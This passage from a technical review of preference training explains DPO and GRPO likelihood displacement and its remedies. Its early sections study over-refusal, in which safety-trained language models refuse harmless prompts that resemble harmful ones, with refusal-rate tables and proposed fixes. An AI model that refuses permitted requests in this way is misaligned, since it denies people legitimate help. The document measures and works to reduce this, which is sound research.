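| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details removed | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column is the best evidence for triggers, because refusals become less common as the prompts become less similar to the training data. When trained on refusals alone, the model declined almost everything, which looks more like the blanket refusal that Zbib and colleagues saw than a response to particular cues.

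Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of ordinary user requests with those of the triggers, and found that the requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is a correlation, and some other property of the refused requests could explain it. Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. When the harmless half of the data consisted of the triggers themselves, paired with helpful answers, the model refused 21% of the ordinary requests. It refused 55% when that half used versions of the triggers with one detail removed, and 60% with the most distant versions. The harmless examples therefore worked best when they closely matched the harmful ones.

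### Harmful and harmless prompts that the model treats alike

Ren and Sutherland's formula for a training step, with its similarity factor $\mathcal{K}$, describes in terms of gradients the same spread that triggers describe in terms of wording. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to safety SFT to examine how training on a harmful prompt and its refusal affects the model's response to a lookalike prompt. They considered only the first token of the response, since it largely determines whether the model will refuse.

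They estimated $\mathcal{K}$ for 25 harmful, 25 lookalike and 25 ordinary prompts. It was high between harmful and lookalike prompts and stayed fairly stable throughout training, so ordinary SFT did little to teach the model to tell them apart. The side effects also extended beyond lookalikes. For a prompt about how hurricanes form, the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The estimates of $\mathcal{K}$ cover only the overall size of the matrix, so they measure how strongly one prompt affects another but not in which direction.

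Chen, Hao and colleagues looked at direction. For a lookalike prompt $x$, let $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal and $g_{\mathrm{help}}$ that of a helpful answer. Let $g_{\mathrm{harm}}$ be the average gradient of the log-probability of refusing the harmful training prompts. A small SFT step of size $\eta$ on those harmful prompts then changes the preference for refusing $x$ by

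$$\Delta\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)\big] \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\mathrm{ref}} - g_{\mathrm{help}},\, g_{\mathrm{harm}}\rangle$$

This is the same kind of calculation as gradient entanglement, except that the inner products are between gradients for different prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chen, Hao and colleagues found that the harmful prompts' gradients were more similar to the gradient for refusing a lookalike prompt than to the gradient for answering it. The expression is then positive, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also favours refusing the lookalike. Refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, so the gradients of different harmful prompts point in similar directions and add up, while those of harmless prompts are more scattered.

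This can happen even when the helpful answer gains probability. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and the inner products with $g_{\mathrm{harm}}$ are 5 for the refusal and 2 for the helpful answer. Their log-probabilities rise by 0.5 and 0.2, while other answers lose probability. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the helpful answer's therefore rises by about 35%.

Chen, Hao and colleagues plotted a model's internal representations of harmful and lookalike prompts in two dimensions. The two groups were visibly apart at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The model thus seems to have information that distinguishes the prompts, but to lose some of it or stop using it before it answers. However, a two-dimensional plot discards most of the representation, so groups that overlap in it may still be separate in other dimensions.

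Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations directly instead of training it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with any of several refusal directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at medium steering strength and closed as the steering grew stronger.

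### How well the fixes work

Each account suggests a remedy. Xue and colleagues added helpful answers to the triggers, in place of general instruction data. Lu and colleagues put a contrastive stage before safety SFT. It pushes the representations of harmful and lookalike prompts apart at a middle layer while the later layers stay frozen. Chen, Hao and colleagues combined a similar contrastive loss with a change to the gradients. They found the ten main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients and removed those directions from the updates on lookalike prompts. Here is how each method compares with SFT that lacks it:

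| Method | Model | OR-Bench prompts not answered | Harmful prompts refused or answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, uncensored version | 99.9% → 59% | 99% → 92% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% |
| Chen, Hao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34% → 23% | 96% → 96% |
| Chen, Hao and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 41% → 27% | 97% → 97% |

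The papers used different safety tests and different ways of recognising refusals, so only the change within a row is meaningful. All the methods reduce over-refusal, mostly with a small loss of safety, but none removes it. Even after Xue and colleagues' fix, the uncensored Llama model refused more than three times as many OR-Bench prompts as the 17% it had refused before safety training. Their data also helped after reinforcement learning, reducing refusals of OR-Bench prompts from 98% to 57%, but the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 8% to 25%.

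Lu and colleagues' method made the models somewhat worse in other ways. A judge preferred the Llama model's answers to the ordinary SFT model's in 46% of head-to-head comparisons, and the Llama model's score on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%. The method's best results, 93% to 98% compliance on XSTest, overstate its performance because Lu and colleagues used the same 250 prompts in the contrastive stage.

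In Chen, Hao and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary SFT data already included 100 lookalike prompts with helpful answers. SFT alone raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance on OR-Bench from 26% to 66%, and the new method added another 11 points. On Gemma-7B-it, the same SFT data lowered compliance from 62% to 58%. Their theory also explains the problem better than the remedy, because the push towards refusal comes from the updates on harmful prompts, while the method changes only the updates on lookalike prompts. Still, the gradient change helped even without the contrastive loss, raising Llama's compliance to 72%.

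Other fixes change the model's role or its decoding. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains models to adopt a role that is both helpful and safe. Compared with ordinary safety SFT, this raised full compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 24% to 42% in a small Gemma model and from 30% to 54% in Llama 3.1 8B. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It uses a system prompt that demands refusal to identify the words the model favours when refusing, then lowers their probabilities during decoding. In one needless refusal by Qwen3-8B, "Sure" was still among the five most likely first words, with a probability of 0.41%.

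### The two failures side by side

| | Over-rejection | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What the model suppresses | Acceptable answers, which in safety training can include refusals | Helpful answers to harmless prompts, relative to refusals |
| How the error spreads | From a dispreferred answer to other answers, often to the same prompt | From harmful prompts to harmless ones that resemble them |
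| Direction | Depends on the pairs and the model; towards compliance in the SORRY-Bench experiment | Towards refusal |
| How researchers measure it | Log-probabilities of preferred responses and other acceptable answers, with samples to check for harm | Refusal rates on lookalike prompts, next to those on harmful prompts |
| What reduces it | Direct support for the preferred response, or pairs with clearly different responses | Helpful answers to lookalike prompts, or training that separates them from harmful ones |

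The remedies can conflict. A developer who sees refusals disappearing may add more examples of refusal, but Zbib and colleagues' runs show how quickly refusal can then spread to harmless prompts. Razin and colleagues trained only on unsafe requests and did not try to preserve helpfulness, so the alternatives that kept refusal rates up may have made the models more cautious elsewhere, which a refusal rate on unsafe requests doesn't measure.

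### Does DPO cause over-refusal?

A typical safety pair contains a preferred refusal and a dispreferred compliant answer to the same harmful prompt. DPO lowers the probability of the compliant answer, which could plausibly make compliant answers to harmless prompts less likely too. Several studies have measured over-refusal before and after DPO, though with different data.

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained two small chat models on 259,000 safety pairs. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to a model after safety SFT. Zbib and colleagues also applied DPO after SFT, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Hausa.

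| Study | Model | Harmless prompts refused before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* | A model after safety SFT | 8.2% | 19.3% |
| Zbib and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 31.3% |
| Zbib and colleagues | ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Zbib and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 17.9% |
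| Zbib and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT on 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 11.0% |

Results are mixed and depend heavily on the preference pairs used. The increases in over-refusal that Zhang and colleagues found amount to eight or nine of XSTest's 250 prompts. When they trained on 30,000 pairs that a language model had scored highly, over-refusal fell below its starting level in both models. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, a more standard way of selecting preference data raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 48%, with perfect safety scores.

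In Hausa, where DPO's results look best, the model lost most of what SFT had taught it. SFT had raised the quality score of its refusals from 0.02 to 0.24, and DPO brought it back to 0.02. False refusals and helpfulness also returned almost to the untuned model's levels. The untuned model had refused every harmful prompt, mainly because it could hardly write Hausa. The DPO model may refuse fewer harmless prompts simply because it gives more answers that neither refuse nor help. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to DPO's objective, which optimises relative preference and does not reward fluency. Over-rejection of fluent refusals would produce the same result, but they did not report the log-probabilities needed to check this.

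The three models in Zbib and colleagues' study that did not become more cautious also refused harmful prompts less often, by 3 to 7 percentage points. DPO therefore mostly made these models more willing to answer, without clearly improving their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Zbib and colleagues' data also allow a comparison between two versions of the preference pairs for harmless prompts. In one version, both answers were helpful, so DPO pushed a helpful answer down. In the other, a refusal replaced the dispreferred answer. If pushing down helpful answers to harmless prompts were a major cause of over-refusal, the first version should have led to many more refusals, but the median difference across four models was only 0.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence against the idea, because both versions still pushed down compliant answers to harmful prompts. Results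 also varied a lot between single runs. With the first version of the data, one Llama model refused 30% of harmless prompts and another refused 75%, although their training runs differed only in the order of the data file.

No study in the table tracked the log-probabilities of helpful answers to harmless prompts, or compared DPO with and without its downward push. The claim that DPO causes over-refusal by pushing down compliant answers is therefore an inference from theory. The gradient entanglement equations allow this effect, which is most plausible when two prompts are similar and both compliant answers begin with "Sure".

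Over-refusal can also occur without that downward push. SFT on refusals has no dispreferred answers, yet it produced the blanket refusal in Zbib and colleagues' runs and nearly all the over-refusal studied in the 2026 mechanism papers. To test whether the push adds to over-refusal, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same safety pairs, one with the push and one without, until both refuse the same share of harmful requests. They could then compare how often each copy refuses harmless lookalike prompts, and how much the log-probability of helpful answers to those prompts has fallen.

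## The same effect in reinforcement learning and image models

Like DPO, reinforcement learning lowers the probability of some answers, in its case ones that the model has just written. Developers of image and video models have also adapted DPO to their own data. In both settings, good outputs can lose probability for much the same reasons as in DPO on text.

### Group relative policy optimisation

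Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a program or reward model scores them. In maths, the reward $r_i$ is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

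$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. The result $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. If the model has hardly changed since it wrote the answers, each update moves the parameters roughly in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})$$

so answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, if one ignores their effects on each other.

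If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73, so the rarer outcome gets the stronger push. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO with such rewards amounts to preference optimisation between the correct and wrong answers in a group.

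### How a wrong answer passes on its penalty

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem for rewards that depend only on the finished output. A correct step in a wrong answer therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake.

In one of Deng, Ren and colleagues' examples, the model has to count the odd prime numbers below 30. One wrong answer lists all the primes correctly but omits 29 from the odd ones, so it gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the whole answer, including the correct list of primes.

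When several answers contain the same step after identical text, their pushes on it add up. If all eight answers in the first example share an opening, the pushes cancel. But if a correct step occurs in one of the two correct answers and five of the six wrong ones, the total is about −1.2, and the step becomes less likely. *DaGRPO* (2025) argues that such conflicts can make a model unlearn valid reasoning patterns because they happened to occur alongside mistakes.

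More often, two answers contain the same step in slightly different words. The penalty then spreads through similar hidden embeddings, as it does in DPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues extended Razin and colleagues' formula from pairs to groups and used it to rank problems by how little their correct answers should gain from an update. For one model, six of the ten top-ranked problems were also among the ten with the smallest measured gains, compared with about two expected from a random ranking.

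### Lazy likelihood displacement

In GRPO, a correct answer may gain very little probability without actually losing any. Deng, Ren and colleagues therefore define lazy likelihood displacement more broadly than ordinary displacement. It occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ if

$$\ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) < \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is zero or a small positive number. With $\epsilon = 0$, the answer must have lost probability. A positive $\epsilon$ also covers answers that gained almost nothing even though training rewarded them.

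The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and the researchers kept the problems with both correct and wrong answers. For each one, they applied one GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and reset the model. They then repeated the test without penalising wrong answers.

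Under GRPO, the correct answers to many problems barely gained log-probability, and in the DeepSeek model a significant share lost some. Without the penalties, the gains were much larger, often several times as large for the problems that had gained least under GRPO. Only the penalties differed, so they caused the gap. The researchers read the wrong answers to the problems with the smallest gains and found that they were nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format.

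For some problems, the correct answers rose more in likelihood with the penalties than without them. In a full training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 19.1 to 41.1, while training only on correct answers raised it to 39.8. The difference is small, as a single problem on one of the benchmarks changes the average by 0.7 points. But it gives no reason to drop the penalties altogether, even though dropping them raises the likelihood of correct answers far more overall.

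### Softening the penalty on shared tokens

Deng, Ren and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on selected tokens. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), gives the token at position $k'$ of wrong answer $j$ the score

$$s_{j,k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_{i,k},\, h^-_{j,k'}\rangle$$

The sums run over all positions $k$ in all correct answers $i$, and the coefficients $\alpha^-$ compare the model's predictions at the two positions, as in the theory for DPO. A high score means that penalising this token would strongly suppress the correct answers. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies the token's penalty by a factor below 1. The threshold depends on how strongly the tokens in the correct answers support one another. In the example about primes, high-scoring tokens included "prime", "odd" and "intersection".

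The researchers repeated the single-update test with no penalty on the selected tokens. For every problem, the correct answers gained more log-probability than under GRPO. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, so the improvement came mainly from choosing the right tokens.

The full training runs gave these average scores on the five benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
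|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

The average score improved every time, but results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. For the 3B model, the whole gain came from five more correct answers on one small competition set, and scores on two larger benchmarks fell. So the evidence that NTHR protects the likelihood of correct answers is stronger than the evidence that it improves models at maths.

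Other methods divide the credit within an answer differently. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, which uses a separate model to find the first wrong step, then rewards everything before it and penalises the rest. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model writes several continuations of the same partial answer, and the loss excludes the part they share. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, weight each token by how closely its update aligns with the direction that would raise a reward model's score. Their method beat GRPO in all four settings they tried.

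### Collapse in search agents

A search agent writes a query, reads the results and either searches again or answers. GRPO training often fails for such agents, with the reward rising for a while and then falling to zero. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that lazy likelihood displacement drives this collapse.

They describe three phases. At first, the reward rises but the likelihood of correct responses hardly changes. Between about steps 60 and 120 of their main example, this likelihood falls slowly while the reward keeps rising and the gradients stay stable. After step 120, the likelihood drops sharply, the gradients grow very large and training collapses. In single-update tests between steps 120 and 140, correct responses became less likely on more than half of the questions.

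The second phase isn't necessarily harmful. The expected reward depends on the total probability of correct responses, so it can rise while each one becomes less likely, if the model spreads its probability over more of them. The third phase is clearly harmful because the model starts to write nonsense.

This failure also differs from the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on a few tokens. Before the collapse, the model's predictions became much more spread out, while response length and the number of valid searches stayed about the same.

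Deng, Li and colleagues attribute the falling likelihood to two properties of the wrong responses:

- **They resemble correct ones.** A wrong response often begins with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response did. GRPO penalised these searches too, and the likelihood of the first search fell faster than that of the next action.
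- **They are unlikely.** From about step 80, wrong responses were consistently less likely than correct ones. An unlikely token produces a larger gradient, so each penalty has more effect on similar correct responses.

Search results make the second problem worse. The model didn't write them, and although GRPO doesn't train on their text, they stay in the context for everything the model writes next. Each additional search lowered the likelihood of the model's responses. Low likelihood leads to larger gradients, which lower the likelihood further. The researchers call this cycle a "death spiral".

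Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when a response with a zero or positive advantage becomes less likely. It treats each action, such as a search or a final answer, separately. If $\Delta_k$ is the fall in the log-probability of the action's $k$-th token since the responses were sampled, the penalty is proportional to

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k \Delta_k > 0\Big]\,\sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

An action whose three tokens change by −0.5, +0.1 and +0.1 has become less likely overall, so it receives a penalty of 0.5. If the changes are −0.5, +0.4 and +0.3, the action has become more likely and there is no penalty.

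Plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models that the researchers tested, and none of them collapsed with LLDS. The strength of the penalty mattered. In one model, training collapsed at about step 200 without it and at about step 220 with a weight of 0.01, but remained stable with a weight of 0.2. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks:

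| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% | 36.0% (44.0% with a variant that encourages more searches) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before each collapse, so part of the improvement probably comes from being able to train for longer.

These experiments show that preventing falls in likelihood prevents collapse. They are weaker evidence that displacement is the original cause, because LLDS also limits how far each update can move the model, which might stabilise training whatever causes the collapse. Comparing LLDS with an equally strong limit applied regardless of which responses were losing likelihood would help settle this.

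### Models that describe images and videos

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its training pairs often contain two descriptions of the same image that share most of their words, but one mentions an object that isn't there. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made some of their dispreferred responses by cutting a preferred one short and letting the model finish it, sometimes without the image. Lowering the probability of such a response can also lower the probability of the names of objects that are in the image. The researchers argue that the probability then moves to words common in similar texts, so the model invents more objects.

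Their loss weakens only the push on the dispreferred response. With $r_+$ and $r_-$ for the implicit rewards of the two responses, it is

$$-\log \sigma(r_+ - a\,r_-), \qquad a = \frac{r_+ - \tau}{r_-}, \qquad \tau = 0.1\,\big(|y^+| + |y^-|\big)$$

The method limits $a$ to values between 0 and 1 and treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient. Suppose the two responses have 200 tokens in total, so the target margin $\tau$ is 20. If $r_+ = 5$ and $r_- = -10$, the margin is 15, which is below the target, and $a$ stays at its maximum of 1, as in DPO. If $r_+ = 10$ and $r_- = -20$, the margin is 30, which is above the target, and $a$ drops to 0.5. This halves the push on the dispreferred response relative to the push on the preferred one.

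Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 preference pairs. Under DPO, the 14B model's implicit reward for preferred responses first rose, then fell to about 2, while its reward for dispreferred responses fell to −25. Because the reward for preferred responses was still positive, the DPO model gave them more probability than the reference model did. Under ACPO, the two rewards were about 10 and −20.

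DPO nevertheless lowered the 14B model's score on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in an image, from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. Results for the 8B model were similar. Both methods reached similar margins on the same data, so a smaller margin doesn't explain ACPO's advantage. But another method, which only adds a fixed adjustment to DPO, scored 89.0 with the 14B model, although it did no better than DPO with the 8B model. DPO also slightly improved how well the 14B model followed instructions.

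Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, weaken the push according to how unlikely the dispreferred response has become. They multiply its log-ratio by

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{t}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ is a chosen floor and $t$ controls how gradually the weight changes. The weight is close to 1 for responses well above the floor and close to 0 for those well below it. On MMBench, a broad test of vision-language skills, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 84.9 both before training and after DPO, 86.2 after SFT and 89.6 with the new method. That method also begins with a modified form of SFT, so the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

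In *LEANPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred responses both fell more steeply in a video-language model than in a text model. They suggest that complex video content makes displacement worse, but the two models also differed in other ways. Their remedy combines a reward based on average log-probability per token with new training pairs. The model generates the preferred response with the correct answer as a hint, and the dispreferred one from a distorted version of the video.

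The new pairs account for much of the benefit. On Video-MME, a test of video understanding, the original model scored 38.8. DPO raised this to 41.4 with the existing pairs and 42.4 with the new ones, and the full method reached 43.6. The choice of pairs mattered more for detailed descriptions, where DPO lowered the score from 23.3 to 19.0 with the existing pairs but raised it to 26.3 with the new ones.

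### Models that generate images and videos

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. During training, developers add noise to an existing image and the model predicts that noise. The prediction error takes the place of log-probability, and a lower error means the image is more likely under the model.

Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO loss to the model's denoising errors. Let $L_+$ and $L_-$ be the errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, each relative to the reference model. The loss is $-\log \sigma(-\beta(L_+ - L_-))$. Like the loss for text, it depends only on a difference, so it can fall while both errors rise. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022.

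They protect the preferred image by multiplying the dispreferred image's gradient by a factor $\lambda$. For a small step, the error on the preferred image doesn't rise if

$$\|\nabla L_+\|^2 - \lambda\,\langle \nabla L_+, \nabla L_-\rangle \ge 0$$

This is the gradient entanglement condition with an adjustable weight, $\lambda$. If the squared norm is 4 and the inner product is 5, $\lambda$ can be at most 0.8, so DPO's value of 1 would increase the error. If the inner product is zero or negative, the dispreferred image's gradient does not harm the preferred image, and the method leaves that gradient unchanged.

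Calculating both gradients over all the parameters would take a lot of computation, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the model's output instead. Because this is an approximation and the guarantee holds only for small steps, they reduce $\lambda$ further as a safety margin.

With this change, the error on preferred images fell early in training and stayed low. Five automatic scorers rated the resulting images higher than those from ordinary Diffusion-DPO 68% of the time on average. For SDXL, a larger image generator, the figure was 55%. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO had still beaten the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 67% of comparisons, so rising errors on preferred images did not mean the model got worse overall.

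The safety margin complicates the explanation. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cuts the permitted $\lambda$ by 90%, from 0.8 to 0.08 in the example. When the two gradients conflict, this removes most of the push on the dispreferred image, which makes the method similar to SFT on preferred images. On ImageReward, one of the five scorers, plain SFT scored 0.66, protected Diffusion-DPO 0.62, and ordinary Diffusion-DPO 0.17. Protecting a different preference loss, DMPO, gave the best result, 0.71.

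Video generators have the same problem when both videos in a pair come from the same original clip. *DenseDPO* (2025) notes that many of their pixels are then identical, and that developers usually add the same noise to both. According to its analysis, the dispreferred video's training signal then suppresses the preferred one's at every step, not just on average. *Reg-DPO* (2025) adds an SFT term to DPO for video generation, which directly supports preferred outputs, as some language-model losses do.

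### What on-policy sampling does and doesn't prevent

Because GRPO regularly samples new answers, it should cause less squeezing than training on off-policy answers. Experiments in which models train only on wrong answers support this. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that such training can improve accuracy without reducing the diversity of outputs, whereas training only on correct answers reduces it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found more varied predictions after training on wrong answers alone, but concluded that models need both correct and wrong answers. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), wrong answers alone were enough when a model was already good at the task, while correct answers alone worked better when it was weak.

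On-policy sampling doesn't make correct and wrong answers less alike, and may make them more alike, because a model tends to reuse its own reasoning and phrasing. With enough samples, training would on average raise the probability of a step that improves the chance of success, even if that step also appeared in many wrong answers. But GRPO uses small groups (five responses per question in the search experiments), so a useful step can appear mostly in wrong answers by chance.

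Fresh sampling also can't keep a search agent's responses likely, because the model doesn't generate the search results in its context. Zhang, Cai and colleagues report that in vision-language training, simple on-policy sampling still leads to sudden large gradients when the model already assigns very low probability to most of the wrong answers.

The source of the preferred response matters too. When Wang, Huang and colleagues used reference answers as the preferred responses, DPO barely changed the Video-MME score, leaving it at 38.7. The score was 42.4 when the model had written both responses. The dispreferred responses also differed between these runs, so the preferred ones may not explain the whole gap. Fu and colleagues trained image generators on fixed collections of image pairs, so they didn't test whether new samples would keep the error on preferred images from rising.

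## Remedies that change the training loss

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the loss. Some new losses favour keeping the preferred response likely, some push the dispreferred response down less strongly, and some stop favouring a wider margin once it reaches a target.

Two outcomes from the first section help to compare these remedies. Here $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, relative to the reference model. In the "joint fall", $\Delta_+ = -12$ and $\Delta_- = -26$. In the "intended outcome", $\Delta_+ = +2$ and $\Delta_- = -12$. The margin, $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$, is 14 in both, so with $\beta = 0.1$ they have the same DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)) = 0.220$.

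### Several losses on the same small model

*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares DPO with four alternatives on Pythia-410M, using the same 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and $\beta = 0.1$ throughout. The table shows the average changes in log-probability on held-out data:

| Loss | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
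| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, gate based on the whole response | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, gate based on the least likely tokens | +1.30 | −7.60 | 8.90 | −3.86 |

Every loss that largely stopped the fall in preferred responses also ended with a much smaller margin. IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO reached the same margin, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training less far. Gate-DPO left the preferred responses 2.1 higher and the unrelated texts 6.4 higher than IPO did, so how a model reaches a given margin matters. But IPO had already removed most of the fall in preferred responses. Stopping a DPO run at a margin of about 8.5 would show how much training less far helps on its own.

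There is less evidence from larger models. Gate-DPO raised the likelihood of preferred responses in LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B on both Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For DPO-Shift, IPO and Cal-DPO, the paper gives only the change in the likelihood of dispreferred responses at this size. In Qwen1.5-7B, this fell by 10.45 under DPO, 9.20 under DPO-Shift, 2.16 under IPO, 1.07 under Cal-DPO and 0.77 to 1.58 under Gate-DPO, much the same pattern as in the small model. In LLaMA-7B, it changed by less than 1 under every loss, which is little evidence of which loss is best.

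### Raising the preferred response directly

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The added term is lower when the preferred response is more likely, so this loss favours the intended outcome over one in which both responses become less likely. Pang and colleagues used such a term in training on maths, and a similar one preserved refusals in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment.

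The difficulty lies in choosing $\alpha$. The preferred response's gradient now has the weight

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M) + \alpha$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the DPO part contributes 0.05 at the start and the SFT part contributes 1. As the margin grows, the DPO part shrinks towards zero while $\alpha$ stays the same, so training increasingly resembles SFT. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for several values of $\alpha$. The loss still behaved like DPO at 0.01 and 0.1, favoured a high probability for the preferred response at 1, and pulled the model far from the reference at 10. Over 100 passes through a small dataset, the added SFT term drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and, like DPO, moved the model far from the reference.

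The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss over tokens. For a 200-token response, $\alpha = 1$ on the averaged loss is equivalent to $\alpha = 0.005$ on the summed loss. A setting copied from one codebase can therefore be 200 times too strong or too weak in another.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model:

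$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_+ - \Delta_- - \lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta_+)\big]\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the joint fall now has a loss of 4.61, and the intended outcome still has a loss of 0.220. While the penalty is active, the preferred response's gradient has $1+\lambda$ times the weight of the dispreferred one's, which usually satisfies the gradient condition for the preferred response not to fall.

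Once the preferred response is back at its reference likelihood, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same as DPO's. The penalty therefore prevents a fall but does little to raise the likelihood further. In Cho and colleagues' toy network, which had four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPO-Positive left the preferred response to one prompt almost exactly as likely as before. For some prompts, it also failed to suppress responses outside the training pair. A large enough fall in the dispreferred response can still offset the penalty. In the joint fall, the dispreferred response would have to fall by another 60 to do so.

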